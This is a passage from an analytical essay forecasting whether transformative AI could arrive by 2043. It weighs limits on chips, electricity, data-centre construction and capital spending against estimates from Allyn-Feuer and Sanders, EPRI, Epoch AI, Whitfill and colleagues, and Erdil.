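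The date of a war matters as much as its probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that transformative AI is barely achievable by 2043, so if it arrives by then, it will probably do so in the last five years, and even a short delay could be decisive. If a worker needs only 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the industry could have made enough chips by the mid-2030s, and a war after that would leave most of them working unless it also destroyed data centres or their power supply. A war in 2028 would do more damage to the supply of chips but leave about fourteen years for rebuilding. Their 30% figure is therefore hard to carry over unchanged to other assumptions about computing needs. Removing the risk of war would raise their overall estimate modestly, from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

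Factories outside Taiwan can protect the supply of accelerators if Taiwan is cut off, but only if they can do every step. A processor made in Texas or Arizona still needs advanced packaging, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC controls nearly all CoWoS capacity. GlobalFoundries plans to make interposers from 2028, which would replace one part of that process. Until companies outside Taiwan can also attach processors and memory to interposers in large numbers, wafers from American factories will do little to maintain the supply.

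## Electricity and data-centre construction

Accelerators need buildings with enough power and cooling. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker, running the reference workforce of 250 million on H100s would take about 5,000 gigawatts, more than the average output of all the world's power stations combined. Chips 100 times as energy-efficient would need about 50 gigawatts, slightly less than the world's data centres used in 2025. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 57% chance that the world can supply enough power by 2043.

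### From the chip to the whole site

An H100 itself draws 0.7 kilowatts. The rest of the server roughly doubles this, and cooling and other equipment in the building add another 10% to 30%, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by EPRI (the US electricity industry's research institute) and Epoch AI. On these figures, a site must supply 1.5 to 1.8 kilowatts for each H100. Similarly, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

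Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a higher figure, 2 kilowatts, mainly because they assume that cooling doubles the power a server needs. At 1.5 kilowatts, the workforce would need 3.75 terawatts instead of 5.

A site's capacity, in gigawatts, is the most power it can draw at one moment. Its consumption, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy it uses over a period. One gigawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* puts their capacity at about 120 gigawatts in late 2026. Average use is about half of capacity, partly because operators fill new buildings gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Grid companies still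 have to plan for the peak.

The 5 terawatts for the reference workforce is also a peak. Spreading the work evenly over day and night would halve it to 2.5 terawatts.

Operators could save more electricity by running chips more slowly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a test of Nvidia's A100 in which a job used 36% less energy when it took 38% longer. Applied to the whole workforce, this would cut power demand from 5 terawatts to 3.2 but require 38% more chips. That trade-off makes sense only if electricity is scarcer than chips.

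### Power for the reference workforce

The next table gives the power, in gigawatts, needed for 250 million workers at 2 kilowatts per H100. For comparison, the world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, 2026), an average of about 3,300 gigawatts.

| FLOP/s per worker | H100s | Chips 10 times as efficient | Chips 100 times as efficient |
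|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 10¹⁷ | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 10¹⁸ | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

Workers that need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would use one and a half times the world's present electricity on H100s, about 15% of it on chips ten times as efficient, and 1.5% on chips 100 times as efficient. At recent rates of improvement, chips will reach 100 times the H100's efficiency between about 2037 and 2041. These chips might only just be in wide use by 2043, so the middle column is a more cautious guide than the right-hand one.

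Agents like those of 2026 would need much less power. About 12 million H100-equivalents could run 250 million copies of Kimi K2.6 with moderate contexts, and they would draw roughly 25 gigawatts even at the H100's efficiency.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that AI workers could give off as much heat as the Earth receives in sunlight, but this depends entirely on their figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the reference workforce's heat would be about 0.003% of incoming sunlight, far too little to affect the climate directly. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it would be about 0.3% on H100s, or roughly one watt per square metre of the Earth's surface. That would add seriously to global warming, although chips 100 times as efficient would make the effect negligible.

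### Seven levels of power need

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat power as they treat wafers, with seven equally likely levels and a guess at the chance of supplying each one by 2043:

| Gigawatts needed | Chance of supplying them |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 5% |
| Over 10,000 | Under 1% |

The seven chances average 57%. The power levels come from a calculation for 2038 that assumes chips 100 times as efficient as the H100. It gives 30 to 3,000 gigawatts for inference and 2 to 100,000 gigawatts for training. The top of the training range depends on the disputed estimate that training requires about 10³⁵ FLOP.

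For comparison with these levels, they note that California generates about 30 gigawatts on average and the United States about 500. They also argue that timing could matter as much as the total. Investors may not see that AI will pay for so much power until after another dozen years of progress, which would leave builders only a few years before 2043.

Investors have moved sooner than this argument allows for. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA expects another 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. A 67% chance of reaching 100 gigawatts by 2043 now looks much too low. Raising it to 95% increases the average from 57% to 61%. This change and the higher chances for wafers suggested earlier raise the combined figure for chips and power, which multiplies the two chances at each level, from 46% to 54%. The combined figure cannot rise much further because,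 as with wafers, the highest levels contribute almost nothing.

### What data centres use and what the IEA expects

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, an increase of 17% in a year when total electricity demand grew 3%. They used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Consumption at sites built mainly for AI grew by 50%, according to the IEA.

In April 2026, the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. It raised this forecast to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published that November, with AI sites responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Using 1,000 TWh in a year is an average of 114 gigawatts. It would be about 3% of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA expects the world to use in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity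 demand set to surge through 2030*.

The projections already allow for shortages of chips and power equipment. The IEA thinks these shortages make faster growth less likely before 2030, but that growth could exceed its projections afterwards, once new factories have relieved the shortages and more people use AI for demanding tasks. In the IEA's 2025 scenarios, data centres use at most about 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. If world demand keeps growing 3.6% a year after 2030, that share would be about 1,760 TWh in 2035, or an average of 200 gigawatts.

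These figures stop well short of 2043. If data centres average 114 gigawatts in 2030, their electricity use would have to grow 13% a year to average 500 gigawatts in 2042, which is slower than it grew in 2025. Reaching 5,000 gigawatts by 2042 would take growth of 37% a year, and data centres would then use more electricity than the whole world does today.

### The largest sites

An ordinary data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI site can draw more than 100, according to the IEA. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts, and xAI trained Grok 3 at its 150-megawatt Colossus site. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is 43 times the power of the GPT-4 cluster about three and a half years earlier, or growth of nearly threefold a year. The comparison is rough because a training run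 may not use a whole site.

Larger sites are under construction, including two listed by EPRI: a Meta campus in Louisiana of more than 2 gigawatts and an Amazon campus of about the same size for Anthropic. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026, and should reach about 50 once they are complete. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per worker, 50 gigawatts could power only 1% of the reference workforce on H100s, or all of it on chips 100 times as efficient.

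### A forecast for training runs in 2030

One training run can create a local problem even if the world as a whole has plenty of electricity. EPRI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, compared with 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025. The forecast comes from a simple relation between growth rates:

Growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

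Computation for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Power has grown more slowly because chips do more arithmetic per watt and because runs last longer, which spreads the same energy over more days.

EPRI assumes that efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical trends, and the higher one adds one doubling over five years from the change to eight-bit numbers. EPRI also assumes that growth in the duration of training runs slows to between 10% and 20% a year. The largest runs already last about 100 days, and a run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake one that lasted more than 14 or 15 months. Taking the middle of each range gives 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or growth in power of about 2.6-fold a year. Random draws from the ranges mostly gave 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold growth.

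The forecast looks reasonable so far. Starting from Colossus 2, the power capacity of the largest data centre would need to grow by just under 50% a year to reach 4 gigawatts by mid-2030, or slightly more than double each year to reach 16 gigawatts. Both rates are slower than recent growth.

But EPRI did not check whether utilities could deliver this much power, and it doubts that 10-gigawatt training runs are feasible by 2030. It also expects growth in computation to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s. If a run drew 4 gigawatts in 2030 and power demand then grew 2.2-fold a year, by 2039 a run would need more electricity than the world now generates, so the method is useful for a few years ahead but not for 2043.

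### Connections, equipment and permits

The time it takes to build a data centre is often shorter than the time it takes to connect it. Tom's Hardware gives the times for data centres, renewable plants and transmission lines in this table, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the other two:

| What has to be built | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Large data centre | about 1 to 5 years |
| Solar or wind plant | 1 to 5 years |
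| Gas or other thermal plant | about 4 years |
| Nuclear plant | about 10 years |
| Transmission lines | up to 3 to 5 times as long as a renewable plant |

Transmission lines are slow to build because they cross many people's land and often several jurisdictions. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for a grid connection, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The IEA calculates that yearly grid spending has to rise by about half from 400 billion dollars to meet demand up to 2030.

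Data centres cluster in a few regions, which makes the queues there worse. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers plan far more capacity than the peak demand the grid can currently support. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's present peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Such totals exaggerate real demand, since a developer can apply in several places and build in one. The surplus applications still cause delay, because a grid company cannot easily tell which applicants are serious, and may build expensive lines for data centres that are never built.

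Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA, and new gas plants, which usually take four years to build, now have to wait for turbines before they can be finished. Some developers have turned to jet engines, but these are also in short supply, especially their turbine blades.

Sites also need transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level servers can use, and power electronics to distribute the power. The power an AI server draws per unit of space rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027, which will strain manufacturers of both kinds of equipment. Some of the materials in this equipment come from only a few producers, notably in China.

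AI sites put unusual stress on power equipment. When thousands of chips start or finish a step together, the load can change by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

Permits depend increasingly on public opinion. Residents near proposed sites object to higher electricity bills, pollution and land use, and an extended moratorium could delay a project for longer than it would take to build. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA has so far found no clear relationship between growth in data centres and electricity prices. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share of the costs can lower other customers' bills, because it spreads the cost of the grid over more sales. Bills rise if the utility has to build new lines for the data centre and charges everyone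 for them. Governments can therefore reduce opposition by making developers pay for the upgrades they cause, but they can do little about residents' objections to living near a gas plant.

The supply of skilled workers is the hardest of these limits to quantify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list training engineers and technicians among the tasks that would take years if people wanted a billion accelerators. An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually lasts four or five years, so higher wages in 2026 can move electricians between projects and regions but cannot produce many new ones before 2030. Fifteen years is enough time to train several groups of apprentices if they believe the work will last.

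### Gas, solar and nuclear power at the site

Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. In the United States they mostly plan to burn natural gas. By August 2026, planned gas plants linked to US data centres totalled about 180 gigawatts, according to TRT Haber's *Veri merkezleri 2030'a kadar yüzde 70 daha fazla karbon emisyonu yaratacak*. This nearly equals all the gas-fired capacity in the European Union. Developers planned 11 gigawatts in Canada and 4 in the rest of the world.

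Much less capacity than this will be running by 2030. By April, builders had started clearing land or constructing plants for only about a fifth of US on-site gas projects, and the IEA expected 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by the end of the decade. A site without a grid connection also has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so it can keep running when a turbine fails or needs maintenance. On-site plants therefore put more pressure on turbine supply than plants that share reserves through the grid.

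But the extra generators are affordable. At $2 a watt, near the lower end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range for power plants, 1.7 gigawatts of gas capacity costs $3.4 billion, which adds little to Patel's figure of $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre. A company that has already bought the chips loses far more by leaving them unused than by overpaying for electricity. Turbine makers can build new factories over fifteen years, so the turbine shortage should not last into the 2040s. Emissions and gas supply would then be the more important objections to gas power.

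Solar plants take only about two years to build, but data centres also need power at night. A site that draws a constant one gigawatt would need about 5 gigawatts of panels if their output averages a fifth of its maximum. The panels would cover very roughly 100 square kilometres. The site would also need about 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 16-hour night, and gas or a grid connection for long cloudy periods. Such a site is practical in a sunny region with cheap land, but much less so near a northern city.

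Solar power is the main reason to expect that the world could supply much more electricity by 2043. In 2023, the world was installing about 150 gigawatts of panels a year, enough for an average output of 30 gigawatts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that if installations grew by more than 20% a year, the panels added each year would supply over 1,000 gigawatts on average by 2043. The IEA now expects renewable capacity of all kinds to grow by almost 4,800 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, according to Infobae. If this new capacity produces a fifth of its maximum output on average, each year's additions will supply about 160 gigawatts. That includes wind and hydropower, but it is still a large step towards an extrapolation that looked optimistic in 2023.

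Nuclear plants produce steady power on little land, which suits data centres, but they take about a decade to build, so they can contribute little before 2030 and a good deal by 2043. Data-centre companies have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. The total was 25 gigawatts about a year earlier, according to Development Docket's *Data Center Electricity Demand Surged 17% in 2025, Will Double by 2030* (2026). These reactors would supply almost enough power for the reference workforce at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on chips 100 times as efficient as the H100. But the customers are committed only if the developers meet the conditions, and a new reactor design can easily run late. Reactors ordered after about 2033 would probably not be ready by 2043.

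### Several sites, or none on Earth

Inference is easy to split between sites, since each agent needs only a small group of chips. Training is harder to split up because all the chips working on a model have to exchange results frequently. Google still trained its Gemini models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked training sites 15 to 50 miles apart. According to EPRI, signals travel fast enough in principle to connect sites thousands of miles apart, though this lowers efficiency and requires a lot of new optical fibre.

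Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry that a training run might need 10 to 100 gigawatts in a single metropolitan area or state, and that much capacity would be extremely hard to build in one place. Splitting the run across ten sites of 1 to 10 gigawatts each would relieve most of that problem. Developers continue to plan giant single sites, probably because some places still have enough power and one site is simpler to run. This suggests that they have not yet had to split runs across sites on a large scale.

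Some companies want to put data centres in orbit. A satellite in a suitable orbit gets almost constant sunlight, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and needs no land, local permit or grid connection. Panels that are 25% efficient would have to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt.

Cooling is harder in orbit than on Earth because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator at 50 °C gives off about 1.1 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides, so one gigawatt of heat requires about 0.9 square kilometres of radiator, and more if sunlight or warmth from the Earth falls on it.

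Launching the equipment is the larger obstacle. If the panels, radiators and computers together weigh 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Fifty gigawatts would take 5,000 flights, or about one a day for fourteen years. Operators would also have to replace the chips every few years and could not easily repair a failed one.

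A solar panel in orbit produces perhaps six times as much energy over a year as the same panel on the ground. But panels are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, and new power lines can solve the lack of grid connections within fifteen years. Orbital data centres could be worthwhile by the 2040s if launches become very cheap and opposition on the ground becomes very strong, but they are a poor reason to expect much more power for AI before then.

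### Energy and connections in the 2020s and by 2040

For the rest of the 2020s, grid connections and equipment will limit AI more than the world's energy supply. The IEA expects total electricity consumption to grow by about 5,000 TWh between 2025 and 2030, with data centres accounting for about 515 TWh, or a tenth, of that growth. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add around 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 in the previous ten, according to Infobae. However, new capacity helps a data centre only if the power can reach its site in time. A line due in 2033 does not help a company that needs power in 2027.

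Most of these delays will have had time to pass by 2040. A developer who applies for a connection in 2028 and waits ten years will have it in 2038. The supply of electricity could then become the limit, depending on how much power each AI worker needs. World consumption is growing by about 1,100 TWh a year, or 126 gigawatts on average. An AI workforce that draws 50 gigawatts would use less than five months of that growth. One that draws 500 gigawatts would use about four years of it, a heavy but feasible demand over fifteen years. One that draws 5,000 gigawatts would use about forty years of it.

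Other users will compete with AI for electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that only about a third of the world's primary energy is used to make electricity, and that replacing oil and gas in cars, heating and industry will take thousands of gigawatts. At the COP31 climate conference, governments discussed raising electricity's share of final energy use from 23% to 35% by 2035. If they succeed, AI will face more competition for power, electricians, turbines and transformers. But faster electrification would also lead manufacturers to expand the factories that make this equipment, which would help AI later.

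Sites that exist by 2030 will make the task easier, since a grid connection lasts much longer than the chips it supplies. EPRI projects more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide by 2030. If operators refilled those sites with chips 100 times as efficient as the H100, they could run twice the reference workforce at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s without new grid connections, though part of the capacity would go to training and other work. They would also have to rebuild much of the cooling, because newer servers concentrate more heat in one place. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the workforce would need about five times the capacity of these sites.

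At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, AI would need 5 terawatts even on the efficient chips. An older IEA outlook put total world electricity demand in mid-century at 50,000 to 66,000 TWh a year, or an average of 5.7 to 7.5 terawatts, according to Latitude Media's *AI is not a primary driver of electricity demand*. AI would therefore take between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of all the electricity expected by then. Different sites or connections could not make up for that, and the world would have to build power plants far faster than the IEA or current investors in them expect.

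## Spending on AI hardware, and what happens when its growth slows

Factories and power stations expand only if someone pays for what they produce. The computing power that companies add in a year depends on how much they spend and on how much computation each dollar buys:

Growth in new computing power = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

The computing power sold each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024, while price-performance has improved by 30% to 49% a year, depending on the period measured. The rest of the growth came from higher spending, which cannot keep rising at its recent rate until 2043 unless the world economy starts growing much faster.

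### How much of the growth came from money

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than 210 billion dollars on buildings and equipment, known as capital spending, in the third quarter of 2026. They expect to spend 720 to 740 billion over the whole year. Fitzgerald's comparison with 2024 implies that they spent about 250 billion that year, so their spending would nearly triple in two years, or grow about 70% a year.

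The observed 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold is the product of 1.7-fold growth in spending and 1.49-fold growth in computing power per dollar. If spending had stayed flat, computing power sold would have grown only 1.5-fold. Counted in doublings, higher spending accounts for almost three fifths of the increase.

The share looks larger in 2026. The four companies spent 497 billion dollars in cash in the first nine months, up 93% from 257 billion a year earlier, according to a Turkish financial report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. If the amount of computing power sold still grows 2.5-fold this year, each dollar buys only about 30% more of it than in 2025. Expensive memory is one likely reason. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.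 Companies also pay for buildings well before they fill them with chips.

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and leave out companies such as Oracle. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending by all companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

### Fifty per cent a year

If spending by the four companies grows by 50% a year from 725 billion dollars in 2026, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach 3.7 trillion in 2030 and 19 trillion in 2034. If the world economy grows from about 110 trillion dollars to 160 trillion over those eight years, spending on AI hardware and its buildings would equal nearly 12% of world output in 2034 and about half by 2038. The world currently invests roughly a quarter of its output in buildings and equipment of all kinds, from houses to railways.

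Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 38 billion dollars up front. At that price, 19 trillion dollars would buy nearly 500 gigawatts of data centres in one year, about equal to the combined average output of all US power stations.

Growth in spending must therefore slow well before 2043, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. That exception matters because investors would have good reason to spend this much on AI that could do most work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate every task, and the best level of investment quickly rises above 10% of world output. But investors in the model know that the training run will work, while real investors have to commit the money before they find out.

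### Cash, debt and revenue

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In a June 2026 analysis of these four companies and Oracle, Epoch AI found that this cash had grown 23% a year since early 2023, while capital spending had grown 70% a year. It projected that spending would exceed cash around the third quarter of 2026, which was about right. In the first nine months of the year, the four companies generated 498 billion dollars in cash, only 1 billion more than they spent. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the crossover in the second quarter.

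The companies remain very profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. But if they increase spending further by more than their cash grows, they have to fund the difference with savings, loans or new shares. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in those nine months, after spending more than 66 billion dollars on buybacks a year earlier. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they also issued 218 billion dollars of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach 1.16 trillion dollars in 2027, 163 billion more than the companies' cash.

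Forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record so far. Wall Street's consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about 485 billion dollars in January to 730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Microsoft cut its forecast by 5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes this to other companies delivering data-centre capacity late, which suggests that limited supply caused the cut.

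Lenders will keep lending only if they expect enough revenue. At a minimum, revenue has to cover the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out. If everything lasts five years, the spending in the 50% example would require about $1.9 trillion of revenue in 2030 and $9.7 trillion in 2034, before electricity, staff, interest or profit. Buildings last longer than chips, so the true minimum is somewhat lower.

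Current revenue is far smaller but growing very quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue rate at over 40 billion dollars in August and Anthropic's at 65 billion at the end of July. Their combined rate rose from 30 billion at the start of the year to 105 billion by August. The whole market for generative AI, which writes text and code or makes images, was approaching 200 billion. The market would have to grow by about 75% a year to reach 1.9 trillion in 2030, which is much slower than the two companies are growing now.

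The revenue figures are rough. An annual rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it can overstate what a company will earn if customers leave. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger in comparison. Growth may have begun to slow. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again.

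Still, revenue has started to catch up with the cost of computing. Anthropic's 2025 figures, as reported by Epoch AI, imply that it spent about 6.8 billion dollars on computing and had 4.5 billion in revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly 10 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is an annual rate of about 40 billion, or about 60% of its annualized revenue in July. But OpenAI expected to spend 50 billion dollars on computing in 2026, more than its annualized revenue in August.

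The requirement for 2034 is much harder to meet. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in 2025 that people whose jobs can be done remotely earn about 20 trillion dollars a year worldwide. Revenue of 9.7 trillion dollars would be nearly half of that, and an AI that costs less than the worker it replaces brings in less than that worker's wage. Spending can keep growing by 50% a year into the mid-2030s only if AI has taken over a large part of office work by then, or created new work of similar value.

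### The laboratories' growing share

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world total because their share has risen. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share is probably still below half if the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included.

This source of growth can run out quickly. In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing can grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling, worldwide capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips.

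A company can also devote more of its computing to one training run. According to Epoch AI, a leading run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold. At those rates, a single run would occupy every AI chip in the world after about five to seven years. Companies would reach the limit earlier because they also need chips for customers and experiments.

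Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, companies would add about 49 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 73 million in 2028. The total sold would rise from about 50 million to 100 million and then 170 million. Growth in the total would fall towards 1.5-fold a year, but this would take several years because spending in 2026 is already very high compared with the existing stock.

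### Epoch AI's case that the trends hold until 2030

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, treats continued growth as the default. If the trend holds, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 1,000 times as much as the leading models at the time of the forecast. The hardware for such a training run would cost around $200 billion. As in its 2024 study, Epoch AI finds no shortage of data, chips or power that would clearly prevent this by 2030.

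It treats investment as the largest uncertainty. It gives three reasons to expect continued investment: AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, builders had already planned the next generation of data centres up to 2028, and automating even part of remote work would be worth trillions of dollars. Growth in investment could still slow if investors lost confidence, governments restricted AI or supplies ran short. If new models stopped improving much, companies might cut back on training and earn what they could from existing models.

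The financial part of this argument has held up well. Revenue has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed, and the four largest spenders now spend more than 200 billion dollars every quarter, although they spread it over many sites. Epoch AI thinks that more computing will keep improving performance on tasks where AI already makes progress, but says that nobody can tell from such trends when AI will be able to do every kind of mental work. Its forecast ends in 2030, around the time when the laboratories may have used up most of their room to take a larger share.

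### From slower computing growth to later dates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown would delay new abilities. It measures ability by the time horizon, a statistic from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

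In their model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing, and new ideas may get harder to find as the old ones are used up. In the long run this gives:

Growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental computing

Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Training and algorithms then both depend on computing. If the two kinds of computing grow together, the time horizon grows in proportion:

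Future growth in time horizon = future growth in computing × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in computing)

Growth here means doublings per year. If computing takes twice as long to double as before, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from computation. The time horizon rose with training computation at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it covered only two families.

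They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With those projections, the model predicts that an AI that completes one-month tasks 50% of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A goal six doublings away then takes four years instead of three and a half, and a goal ten doublings away takes almost nine years instead of six. If AI has improved faster since 2025 than the old trend, the delays are also shorter, because less remains to be done when spending slows.

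A time horizon measured on software tasks also provides little evidence about how well AI can do construction work or negotiate, and an AI that succeeds half the time may not be cheap to employ. The most useful result for 2043 is that a slowdown around 2030 could delay transformative AI by several years, but it could still arrive before the deadline.

### Erdil's case for several decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years (2045) until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance of it within ten years. His estimate started from Nvidia's sales, which would reach the 20 trillion dollars paid for remote work in seven or eight years if they kept growing at their average rate. But very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under 1 billion dollars to 800 billion, and has since doubled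 at most twice more after adjusting for inflation. Erdil therefore assumed that the growth rate of AI revenue would fall by about 30% with each doubling.

The slowdown has not happened yet. Erdil put the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars in April 2025, and by June 2026 it was about $175 billion. This growth weakens his case for an early slowdown, but the internet boom also lasted ten years before it ended.

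His observation about revenue per chip has held up better. He calculated that AI revenue was only about 10,000 dollars a year per H100-equivalent, and that this had barely changed since ChatGPT appeared even though models had become much more capable. If 25 to 30 million H100-equivalents were operating in mid-2026, as Epoch AI's growth estimates suggest, revenue was then 6,000 to 7,000 dollars a year for each. Revenue still seems to grow mainly because companies install more chips, so slower growth in chips could slow revenue growth too.

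Erdil also expects the first AI able to do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the people who do it now. He assumes that each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and suggests that AI will become more important than human work around the time its total computing power exceeds that of all human brains. Matching 8 billion brains would take about 8 billion H100-equivalents, 160 times the total expected by the end of 2026.

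The table shows when the world would have that many in use at different rates of spending growth. The dates are based on sales of 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and an assumed chip life of five years. The two ends of each range use price-performance gains of 30% and 49% a year.

| Growth in spending per year | Growth in computing power sold per year | Year with 8 billion H100-equivalents | Capital spending in 2034 (trillion dollars) |
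|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.2- to 2.5-fold | 2032 to 2033 | 51 |
| 50% | 2- to 2.2-fold | 2033 to 2034 | 19 |
| 23% | 1.6- to 1.8-fold | 2034 to 2036 | 3.8 |
| 0% | 1.3- to 1.5-fold | 2038 to 2043 | 0.7 |

The 23% row assumes that spending grows only as fast as the companies' cash has, which they could afford. This slower growth delays the date by just two or three years compared with the 70% row, at a small fraction of the cost. Flat spending delays it by six to ten years.

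Erdil's threshold is also stricter than his reasoning requires, since most people do not do remote work. If AI only had to match a tenth of the world's brains, there would be enough chips sometime between 2032 and 2034, even with flat spending. So a requirement of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker does not by itself support a date as late as 2045. Erdil's long timeline depends more on his expectation that AI will be slow to master the messy parts of ordinary jobs.

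### Whether the fast years are the likeliest

The same facts can support an argument that transformative AI will arrive early. If computing is growing faster now than it can later, AI developers are reaching new scales of training unusually quickly, and the 2020s may be the most likely decade for it to arrive.

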